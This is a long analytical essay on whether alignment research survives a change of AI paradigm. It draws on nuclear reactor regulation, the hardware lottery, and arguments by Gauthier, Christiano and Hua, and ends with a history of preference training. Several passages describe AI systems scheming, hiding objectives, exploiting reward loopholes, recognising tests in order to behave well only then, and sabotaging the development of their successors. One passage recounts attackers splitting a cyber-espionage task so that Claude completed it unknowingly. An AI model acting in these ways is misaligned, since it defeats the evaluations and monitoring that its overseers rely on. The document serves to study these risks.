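The numbers were harder to apply to other reactor designs. Failure rates for water pumps are little help in predicting how often the machines that circulate helium will fail. Even the usual measure of safety, how often an accident damages the core, needs a new definition for a molten-salt reactor, because its fuel is already liquid.

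Defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that no single failure releases radioactive material, also applies to any reactor, but the barriers differ by design. A light-water plant relies on the metal tubes that hold its fuel, a steel vessel and a strong, nearly airtight building. In a modern gas-cooled design, the coating on each grain of fuel is one of the main barriers. In 2018, the NRC's commissioners accepted that designers could justify a different set of barriers in place of the traditional building.

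Similarly, if AI architectures changed, alignment researchers might still be able to use a procedure for listing the ways a system could cause harm and the safeguards that would have to fail first, even if the procedure's numerical thresholds no longer applied.

### Part 53

The NRC's attempt to fix the problem is a regulation called Part 53. Congress ordered it in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which required a "technology-inclusive" framework that can apply to any type of reactor. Such rules set the level of safety a plant must reach, rather than the equipment it must use, and let the developer use risk analysis to show how the plant will reach that level.

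The NRC published a proposed version of Part 53 in October 2024 and issued the final rule on 25 March 2026, well before the end-of-2027 deadline reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April. According to the NRC, this was the first major update to its reactor licensing standards since 1956, when the AEC issued the original rules, Part 50. Developers can choose to apply under Part 53 or the older rules.

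In November 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for four helium-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that it was the first US permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The developers had applied in 2025, before Part 53 existed, and the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the plant under Part 50. The staff used guidance written for non-light-water reactors and accepted some departures from it.

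So a determined developer could get past the old rules, at least once the regulator had written suitable guidance. The rules also cannot explain most of the 60-year gap, because American utilities ordered no new reactors of any kind for about three decades after the late 1970s.

Part 53 may itself change. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In July 2026 the agency proposed a further, 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October, a separate NRC rule amended both Part 50 and Part 53 so that developers can draw on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Departments of Energy and War. These changes lower the regulatory part of the switching cost, but builders of gas-cooled plants still lack the decades of construction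 and operating experience accumulated with light-water reactors.

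## Transformers and the chips they run on

Alignment researchers study the systems that AI companies build, just as nuclear safety researchers studied the reactors that utilities bought. Whether alignment researchers can move away from the transformer therefore depends partly on whether AI development is locked in to it.

Hardware is the usual explanation for lock-in to the current AI paradigm. Training or running a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, called matrices. Most developers do this on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple multiplications at once. Others use chips designed for machine learning, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A method that needs a different kind of calculation may run badly on both.

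### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its name. A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that training can adjust that weight. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, by Hooker's dates, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had used it to train networks to recognise images. But deep networks, those with many layers, took about two more decades to become widely accepted.

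Part of the reason was that the processors of the time carried out instructions one after another and fetched data through a single narrow channel, which made matrix multiplication very slow. A few companies built parallel computers in the 1980s, but mostly for LISP and Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. Neural networks got suitable chips by accident, when researchers in the 2000s began using GPUs made for video games. In 2012, a Google team needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

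Unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It is less clear that anyone in 1990 made an avoidable mistake, because deep networks did not yet work well enough to be a real option, and the large collections of labelled photographs later used to show their value did not exist. The history also counts against lock-in, because symbolic AI lost its dominance even though it had its own languages, machines and a generation of students trained to use them.

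Hooker's more recent case is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. Its units send their outputs onward according to how well their predictions agree, which involves operations other than matrix multiplication. Paul Barham and Michael Isard found in 2019 that these operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Capsule networks might have succeeded on other chips, or they might have been a mediocre idea. Hooker accepts that such counterfactuals are hard to settle, and the same is true of the gas-cooled reactors that nobody built in large numbers.

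### Moving software between chips

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured part of the difficulty of leaving the usual hardware. They sampled about 65 functions from each of three popular machine learning libraries (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX) and tested every function on a GPU and on a TPU.

Of the 63 PyTorch functions, 5 failed wholly or partly on the GPU and 28 (44%) did on the TPU. Of the 43 that ran on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The slowdown was worst for a sorting function, which took about 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. The twenty most used functions failed about as often as the rest. But with JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, only two of the 63 functions failed, and more than 90% ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU. The TPU could evidently do the work, but PyTorch lacked good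 software for it.

The failure rates are stronger evidence than the slowdowns, which are probably larger than they would be in practice. Each test was a tiny job, so fixed overhead such as moving data onto the chip took up a far larger share of the time than it would in a training run lasting weeks. Mince and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In 2025, Google and Meta began a joint project to make PyTorch run directly on TPUs. Simpson (2026) reports in *Introducing TorchTPU* that the software supports about 450 basic operations and that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, now run on TPUs. Moving a model to TPUs can require changing only one word in its code. Amazon has built an equivalent for its Trainium chips. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) announced it in the same week of October.

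Getting a model to run on a chip is easier than getting it to run fast. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models fix the size of one component of attention at 64, while current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256. Changes in input length can also force the software to prepare the program for the chip again.

The 5,000 models are also an easier test than the 2023 one. Mince and colleagues tested single functions because popular models would have biased the results towards the operations engineers already care about. TorchTPU shows that established designs can now move to different chips with little effort, but it is weaker evidence about new designs that nobody has downloaded yet.

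### What keeps developers with the transformer

Chips are the most obvious source of increasing returns. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years after that, so chip designers build for workloads already in demand. But the chips mainly speed up matrix multiplication, which benefits any architecture that relies on it, including many besides the transformer.

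Shared software also favors popular architectures. SGLang, a free program for running language models, has more than 1,700 contributors and runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to LMSYS (2026). When one contributor makes a popular architecture faster, every company that runs it benefits, while a new architecture starts without any of this work. But SGLang's TPU version already handles diffusion models for images and video, so a library can expand to cover new designs once there is demand.

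The advantage of trained staff is harder to measure, but the experience of the Chinese developer MiniMax gives some idea of it. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, a survey from late 2025, that MiniMax released a large model with a more efficient form of attention in June of that year, then returned to the ordinary form in its next model. The more efficient form had seemed fine on regular prompts but did poorly on reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Engineers have had years to discover such problems in ordinary transformers, but they must find those of each new design from scratch.

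Raschka reports that Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. The money already spent on chips is a reason to stay with the transformer only if a new architecture would leave them idle, since a company cannot get the money back either way. An architecture built on matrix multiplication would still use the chips.

Trained models are also an investment, and developers can sometimes convert them. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google turned a Gemma 4 transformer into a diffusion language model that revises 256 tokens at once. The conversion used less than 10% as many training tokens as the original model. The converted model generates about 1,500 tokens a second on a single GPU and can still generate one token at a time with only a small loss of quality.

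Switching from the transformer to another architecture therefore takes modest effort if the new one uses the same chips and libraries, but much more if it doesn't. If so, the alternatives that succeed should mostly be close relatives of the transformer.

### The alternatives in use by late 2026

The most common alternatives to the standard transformer are hybrids. In ordinary attention, a model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention and state-space layers keep a running summary of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. The drawback is that everything the model has read has to fit into that summary, so most developers mix the two kinds of layer. Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three with linear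 attention and one with full attention.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* catalogues 138 mostly recent models whose designs are public. Thirty-one of them, or 22%, combine attention with linear or state-space layers. They include Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, had tried the approach on a much smaller model in 2025. Only one of the 138, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. The catalogue leaves out closed models such as Claude and Gemini, and it counts several versions of some model families, so the 22% figure is a rough guide to practice among open developers and little evidence of what closed developers do.

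How far a hybrid departs from the transformer depends on its mix of layers. Olala v1.0 Mini, which Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists as a November 2026 release, has 29 state-space layers and only 7 attention layers, so one could fairly call it a recurrent network with some attention added. But hybrids still generate text one token at a time, and their developers still train them by backpropagation on enormous amounts of text.

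Most diffusion language models are transformers in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. A typical model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so a 2,000-token answer might take 64 rounds instead of 2,000 steps. Inception sells such models and says in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that dozens of enterprises use them in production, including for search, voice and coding products. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the company's latest model, Mercury 3, outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Diffusion models therefore have a market, but Luna and Haiku are small, fast models, and diffusion has not reached the frontier of capability.

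Looping is the smallest departure from the standard transformer. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, sends each token through the same 22 layers twice, and OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses looping too. In September, researchers compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, parameter count and memory. They estimated that looping saves 6.8% to 18% of the computation needed to train a model to a given quality. Raschka calls looping an architectural tweak and credits most of Astra's success to better training methods and data, but looping's effect on safety is a separate question.

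All of these alternatives run on the usual chips, as the hardware lottery predicts. This only weakly supports the hardware lottery, because the same would be true if large neural networks trained by backpropagation were simply the best approach. The spread of hybrids is better evidence, and it suggests that developers are not locked in to the transformer itself. Developers who had strong reasons to keep full attention replaced three-quarters of it once doing so saved enough memory and time. They may still be locked in to the wider family of designs that suit GPUs, but showing that would require identifying a better approach outside that family.

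### Who expects a larger break

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus as sceptics of the transformer. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the first AI with general human-level ability may well use deep learning but will not be a language model. He favours world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change rather than which word comes next. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

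LeCun's proposal would change what a system learns to predict, but a world model is still a neural network and could use the same GPUs. Marcus's might rely heavily on symbolic rules, in which case it would benefit less from GPUs.

Both sides appeal to the human brain. Alexander argues that powerful AI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one and already has general intelligence. In 2020, Hooker used the brain to argue for keeping other options open, because the brain learns from far fewer examples, adjusts its connections locally and runs on about as much power as an electric shaver. Hooker's argument is stronger. The brain shows that some kind of neural network can be generally intelligent, but it differs from a transformer in so many ways that it provides little evidence about whether transformers are enough.

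In 2020, Hooker warned that extra parameters were bringing smaller and smaller gains, and compared scaling up deep networks to building a ladder to the moon. Transformers have since done better than that warning suggested. Astra, which still generates a chain of thought and learns by reinforcement, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles and generalisation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. This gain makes it harder to argue that language models have stopped improving at the kind of problem sceptics care about, though it does not show that they can do everything.

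### Alexander's estimate

Alexander's main argument is that even if powerful AI does need a new paradigm, as sceptics claim, it could arrive soon. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

Suppose a paradigm is *a* years old, and that today is a random moment in its life, as likely to fall in the first tenth as in the last. The paradigm will last at least *t* more years only if the part of its life already over is no more than a/(a + t) of the whole. Every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so that is also the probability:

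chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, which makes it nine years old. Its chance of lasting nine more years is 9/18, or 50%. Its chance of lasting three more is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something displaces it within three years. Alexander's list of landmarks supplies the other dates in this table:

| Last advance of this size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% within | 75% within |
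|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

The forecast depends almost entirely on how big a change one has in mind.

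The rule's record is hard to judge. In 1976, the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, was nine years old, as the transformer is now. The rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. This hardly refutes the rule, which gave a 9/43 (21%) chance of a wait that long. But because it allows for both a three-year wait and a 34-year wait, it is of little use for planning.

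It is also doubtful that today is a random moment, because far more people work on AI now than in 2017. If a breakthrough takes a certain amount of research rather than a certain number of years, and research effort doubles every three years, then the formula should be applied to effort. The median wait then falls from nine years to under three, and the 25% point comes after about 13 months. For much the same reason, Alexander expects change to come faster than Lindy's law predicts. He thinks that in most fields, though, discoveries get harder about as fast as the number of researchers grows, so the intervals between advances stay constant. The intervals on his own list shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2, though the later advances are arguably smaller.

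The formula also gives the transformer a 1 in 10 chance of losing its place in the coming year, falling to 1 in 19 if it reaches the age of eighteen. This decline fits lock-in rather well, since increasing returns would produce it. But in the same essay, Alexander argues that AI companies will not risk a new paradigm while more computation still improves results under the current one. When it stops doing so, he expects them to spend a few months trying out proposals they already have. If he is right, the transformer's age hardly matters, and forecasters need to estimate when scaling will stop working.

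The 25% is also an estimate for discovering something as important as the transformer, not for replacing it. The transformer itself did not replace deep learning in 2017, since it is a form of deep learning. Adoption also takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, although Alexander points out that developers spent most of them scaling up and now have the computing power to train a new kind of model at full size immediately. This holds for a paradigm that runs well on the chips they already own. One that needed different chips would require two or three years of chip development on Hooker's figures, and more time for the software, so it would be unlikely to replace the transformer within three years even if someone discovered it tomorrow.

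## The 2018 warning that a new paradigm would make safety work irrelevant

In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Gauthier asked what a new AI paradigm would do to the safety research that came before it. He had just attended a workshop on AI safety held by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Many researchers believed that solving the safety problems of the next generation of AI would also help with the far more powerful systems expected later. Gauthier thought they were ignoring what he called a paradigmatic gap, the possibility that solutions depend so heavily on the technology of their time that they become useless when it changes.

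Gauthier argued that starting safety research early doesn't help if the research concerns the wrong kind of machine. This challenges the usual reply to people who call powerful AI too distant to worry about, which is that safety research takes decades and so should start now.

### Horses and cars

His example was horse manure in cities. New York had more than 100,000 horses in the 1890s. Their manure dried into dust or washed through the streets in the rain, and the flies it attracted spread typhoid. Sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, and carters hauled the manure to designated blocks. A growing city could not do without horses, so a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Then trams and cars replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem.

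According to Gauthier, a new technology can make safety work irrelevant in two ways. The problem may vanish, as the manure did, or it may remain but need a different solution. Runaway horses injured pedestrians just as cars do, but controlling a horse has little in common with designing an airbag. Cars also brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, which Gauthier thought nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen.

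The sweepers in this example did useful work, because the streets needed cleaning until the cars came. Safety work on current AI is useful for the same reason if current AI can do serious harm. And if nobody in 1890 could have foreseen the dangers of cars, anyone who wanted to prepare for them would not have known what to study. Similarly, the harder it is to foresee the next AI paradigm, the less anyone can do to prepare for it.

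### Nine assumptions, eight years later

Gauthier also made a prediction that people can now check. He listed nine ideas central to machine learning and expected most to be obsolete within decades, though he called this only an intuition.

| Assumption in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system, then release it, and it stops learning | Weakened |
| Reinforcement learning, as a series of separate decisions | Holds |
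| Training examples are independent and come from an unchanging source | Weakened |
| An agent picks each action from a finite list | Holds, but matters less |
| The designer specifies in advance what each action does | Gone |
| Systems learn by small adjustments that follow a gradient | Holds |
| A fixed set of parameters holds what the system knows | Weakened |
| Systems pursue separate, well-defined tasks | Weakened |
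| Probability is the framework for learning and reasoning | Holds |

Reinforcement learning has become more important since 2018. Researchers usually describe it as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this description to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is choosing the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and a judge scores the finished response.

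So the actions still come from a finite list, but the list is now too long to be much use. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, a language model has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. A safety researcher could check every move open to an agent in a small game, but couldn't check all of these answers.

The designer clearly no longer knows what each action does. When a model only writes text, choosing a token only makes the text longer. But the agents in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) also run code and use software tools. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a system for training such agents, describes the effects of their actions as "usually unknown".

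Gradients, by contrast, are as central as ever. Backpropagation calculates them, and a procedure called an optimiser uses them to update the weights. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the developers of leading open models who publish their training recipes have moved since 2025 from the AdamW optimiser to Muon. Both optimisers use gradients. Probability is also still used, at least in the loose sense that a language model gives a probability for every possible next token.

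The remaining four assumptions have weakened. *Teaching AI to learn*, in the publication Transformer, explains that a released model's weights no longer change, and that anything it seems to remember about a user is stored in a separate database it can look up. The system around the network therefore keeps learning after the network itself has stopped. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts such lasting improvements as continual learning, along with agents that revise their own instructions. By that definition, the division between training and use has already started to break down.

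It is less clear whether a model can keep adding knowledge to its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) calls the question undecided. Researchers trained Qwen3 models on invented facts and tracked each fact through 20 to 100 later updates. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact learned to recite it but were much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4.

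Solving continual learning would matter a great deal for safety, because developers now freeze a model before they evaluate and release it. If the model kept learning from its users, the evaluation would describe an earlier version, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests that the techniques may be close, and warns of serious implications for alignment research that assumes frozen weights. Of the nine assumptions, frozen weights is probably the one whose loss would do most to prove Gauthier right.

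The change in training data is more modest. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts preference training, which uses a fixed dataset and treats each response as a single step, with training agents that take many actions in environments they only partly observe. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so its experiences are not independent. This was already true of game-playing agents in 2018 and now applies to language models too. Developers still train these agents on separate tasks, typically rewarding success at the end, but users can give the same model almost any task they can describe.

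Four assumptions still hold, four have weakened and one no longer holds. This neither confirms nor refutes a prediction about decades. If each assumption had the same chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, and five of the nine would fail within 25 years on average, then about two should have failed by now. There would be roughly a one in three chance that only one or none had.

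Gauthier's example of a safety problem was specifying rewards that capture what people want from increasingly capable systems. He thought this problem would matter only if at least four of the assumptions survived: reinforcement learning, unchanging data, discrete actions and actions with known effects. He was right to doubt the last assumption, which no longer holds, but its loss has made the problem harder rather than irrelevant, because it is difficult to reward the right actions when nobody knows in advance what those actions will do.

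His list also misses the change that most alarmed safety researchers in 2026. Fortune reported that part of Astra's reasoning no longer appears in natural language because OpenAI used looping in the model, but a looped transformer could still satisfy all nine assumptions. The list left out readable reasoning because language models did not yet reason in text. This omission supports Gauthier's broader claim that people struggle to foresee the safety problems of later technology.

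### Christiano's case for starting with today's methods

Gauthier was partly answering the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued in November 2016 for working on "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that would match human behaviour without any new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though he claimed only that it had a reasonable chance (above 10%) of being built.

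Part of his argument was about timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, because less work will have been done by then. Prosaic AGI is also more likely if AI arrives soon. Suppose, for simplicity, that prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late. An hour spent on the prosaic case is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and an hour on the others 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the prosaic case deserves slightly more attention even though it is unlikely. But if the factor is five instead of ten, the value of an hour on the prosaic case falls to 0.5 and the conclusion reverses.

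Christiano also put a limit on how much productivity researchers lose by not knowing what AGI will look like. In the worst case, every possible design needs its own alignment method. Researchers who work on the most likely design, which has probability *p*, can then expect a fraction *p* of their effort to be useful. All of it would be useful if they knew the design in advance, so knowing would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive, or four times if *p* is 25%. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that early work is pointless. However, it describes only the average outcome, and in this example there is a 75% chance that none of the researchers' work would be useful.

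Christiano did not expect the worst case, because the alignment proposals of 2016 were too undeveloped to depend much on details such as architecture. Researchers now have methods that work, and some, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, depend heavily on those details. This progress has made the paradigmatic gap a more serious concern than it was when he wrote.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that impossibility is very hard to establish. He added that strong evidence of it would be valuable because it would show that companies could not build AGI first and solve alignment later, which would give them a reason to coordinate.

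Gauthier demanded that a safety method work whether or not the assumptions behind it hold, which is too strict. A method that works only on language models is still worth having, in proportion to the chance that language models turn out to be the dangerous systems. Events since 2016 have raised that chance considerably. Gauthier also made a milder request, that researchers take account of how strong they think the paradigm is, and Christiano's approach fits it well.

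Several people who commented on Gauthier's draft, apparently including Christiano, suggested that safety research might carry over to a new paradigm. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical work but was unsure about the rest. Two others suggested that safety research might bring about the new paradigm, for example through the search for systems that withstand deliberate attacks. If so, it would help replace the current paradigm rather than entrench it.

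### Direct and indirect transfer

The fullest recent argument that safety work would carry over to a new paradigm is Hua's *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first...*, a 2026 LessWrong post from a Redwood Research writing programme. (X-risk is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) Hua considers the case where the first AI capable of taking over is not a language model. It might get much of its ability from a symbolic program, or consist of many agents that are far more powerful together than alone. Hua assumes that it is at least as powerful as current models but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train it to do specific things.

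Direct transfer means using the research on the new system itself. This is easiest for black-box evaluations, which examine only what a system does. Developers could reuse existing tests for dangerous abilities or for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) without changing them.

Researchers could also repeat experiments on a different kind of system. In one kind of experiment, they train a model to have a hidden objective, then see whether other researchers can uncover it. In another, they give a model tasks with loopholes, let it learn to exploit them and watch how it behaves elsewhere. Both need little more than a system that people can train, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work. Hua looked through papers from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, and judges that researchers could replicate most recent alignment work that does not involve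 the chain of thought. That judgment is based on reading the papers, which is weaker evidence than replicating the work would be.

Researchers can reuse an experiment's design on a new kind of system even when the original result doesn't carry over, but they would need time to run the experiment again. If they had three years between the first version of a new system and a dangerous one, they could repeat nearly every experiment. If companies scaled the system up within months, as Alexander thinks they could, researchers would have to choose which experiments to repeat.

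Hua's most fundamental concern is that other systems may generalise differently, carrying what they learn in one situation over to others in unfamiliar ways. The questionnaire for flattery might then fail, and so might experiments on models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Even with language models, researchers are unsure whether a trained-in flaw resembles one that arises naturally, and in a new system the resemblance could be weaker or stronger.

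The new system might also be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Black-box evaluations are the easiest methods to transfer to a new paradigm, but this makes them among the most likely to mislead. Hua finds some hope in the natural representation hypothesis, which holds that different AIs learning about the same world form similar internal concepts. If they do, they may also generalise similarly.

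Indirect transfer means using aligned language models to help build and check whatever comes next. If language models do much of the work of creating their successors, misaligned ones could sabotage the effort or give the successors their own goals. Avoiding this would require models that not only don't scheme, but also try their best on problems where people cannot easily check the answer and don't announce success too early. Trusted language models could also monitor the new system's actions, regardless of how it works internally.

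*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* raises a difficulty for this plan, because a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Claude carried them out without knowing the purpose. A misaligned AI of a new kind could direct aligned language models in the same way. The essay replies that the coordinator of such a system may need a broad view of its work, and that an aligned language model in this role should notice the harm. But this does not help if the coordinator is the new AI. A monitor would have to see enough of the operation to recognise what the separate steps accomplish together.

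Better-aligned language models might also help companies build the new systems sooner. Hua accepts this but sees it as much the same as the existing concern that alignment research speeds up AI development. Hua argues that work on language models keeps some value after a change of paradigm, but not that more people should do it, and leaves open whether it is a better use of researchers' time than the alternatives.

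### Whether AI takes over research first

Indirect transfer depends on language models becoming capable and trustworthy enough to help before the paradigm changes. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this will happen and whether it would be enough.

In one online debate, the optimist argued that much of the progress in AI comes from many small improvements to data, architectures and training procedures. These combine easily, and even a large change in architecture often keeps most of the earlier parts. Paradigm shifts sometimes make a lot of earlier work obsolete, but they are rare in many fields. Safety research might therefore not face one before AI can do every kind of intellectual work better than people, who could then hand over the remaining research. The optimist thought that careful use of current methods might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps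 25%, and was open to a considerably lower figure.

The pessimist considered it obvious that the paradigm would change before superintelligence. Even if AI took over most research first, the pessimist thought that handing it the alignment problem would be dangerous because of "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a quick review but is not. An AI might produce alignment research that works on language models but fails on their successors, and people who did not understand what carries over between paradigms could not tell. The AI would also have to ensure that the more powerful AIs it built stayed aligned, and that the ones they built did too. The pessimist argued that people could be confident of all this only after solving the hardest parts of the problem they wanted to hand over.

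The optimist replied that people could assess an AI's honesty and judgement from other kinds of work, without checking whether its alignment research generalises. People already rely on experts whose work they cannot check. But they know far more about how human experts behave when nobody is checking than about how AI does. To trust an AI, they would need evidence that good conduct on tasks they can check predicts good conduct on tasks they cannot. Direct transfer faces a similar difficulty, but here it arises within a single system.

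The two sides did agree that developers could, for the sake of safety, keep using today's methods all the way to superintelligence and turn down every opportunity to change. The pessimist thought this deliberate lock-in very unlikely and doubted that it would work.

*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* questions whether automated research would lead to a new paradigm. AI might become superhuman at the kinds of improvement AI researchers already make, because the results are easy to check. On this argument, automation would speed up progress within the current paradigm but take it no further than it could have gone anyway. AI might then account for most of the hours spent on AI research while people still had to find the next paradigm. Alignment research would benefit less, because it is often hard to tell whether an alignment method has worked. AI could therefore take over most research before the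 paradigm changes and still not be ready to do the part that indirect transfer needs.

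## Training on human preferences, from simulated robots to language models

Preference training has already been through one change of paradigm, so its history helps test whether alignment methods transfer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind successfully used it to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, which learned to pursue a goal from scratch and had no other knowledge. By 2022, OpenAI was using it on language models, which already had broad knowledge from pretraining.

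### The 2017 method

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But it is hard to write a formula that measures, from a robot's sensor readings alone, whether the robot has cleaned a table. A robot that learns from a rough formula may score well and leave the table dirty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge the system's behaviour instead. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to watch, so the team trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements.

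Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model's weights change to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

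A formula connects rewards to comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts over each clip. Then:

chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 for clip 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. People sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

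With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were harder. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than a standard algorithm that learned from the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

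The feedback had to continue throughout training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent moved on to behaviour the reward model had never seen. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

### The move to text

Christiano tried the method on language almost immediately, building a prototype with a colleague in mid-2017. It used a recurrent language model and did not look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to have a working version in the first half of 2018, but it took until September 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a transformer that could already write passable English.

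GPT-2 wrote four continuations of a passage and a person chose the best. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the new model's descriptive writing to the original's 86% of the time. But a model that chases an imperfect reward can forget how to write, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting:

reward = reward model's score − β × log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If training makes a text ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β. The penalty keeps the writing coherent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

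Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model summarised news articles almost entirely by copying sentences from them. The labellers (the people paid to compare outputs) preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The reward model had learned what the labellers preferred, which was not what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

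In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed this mostly by managing their labellers better. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

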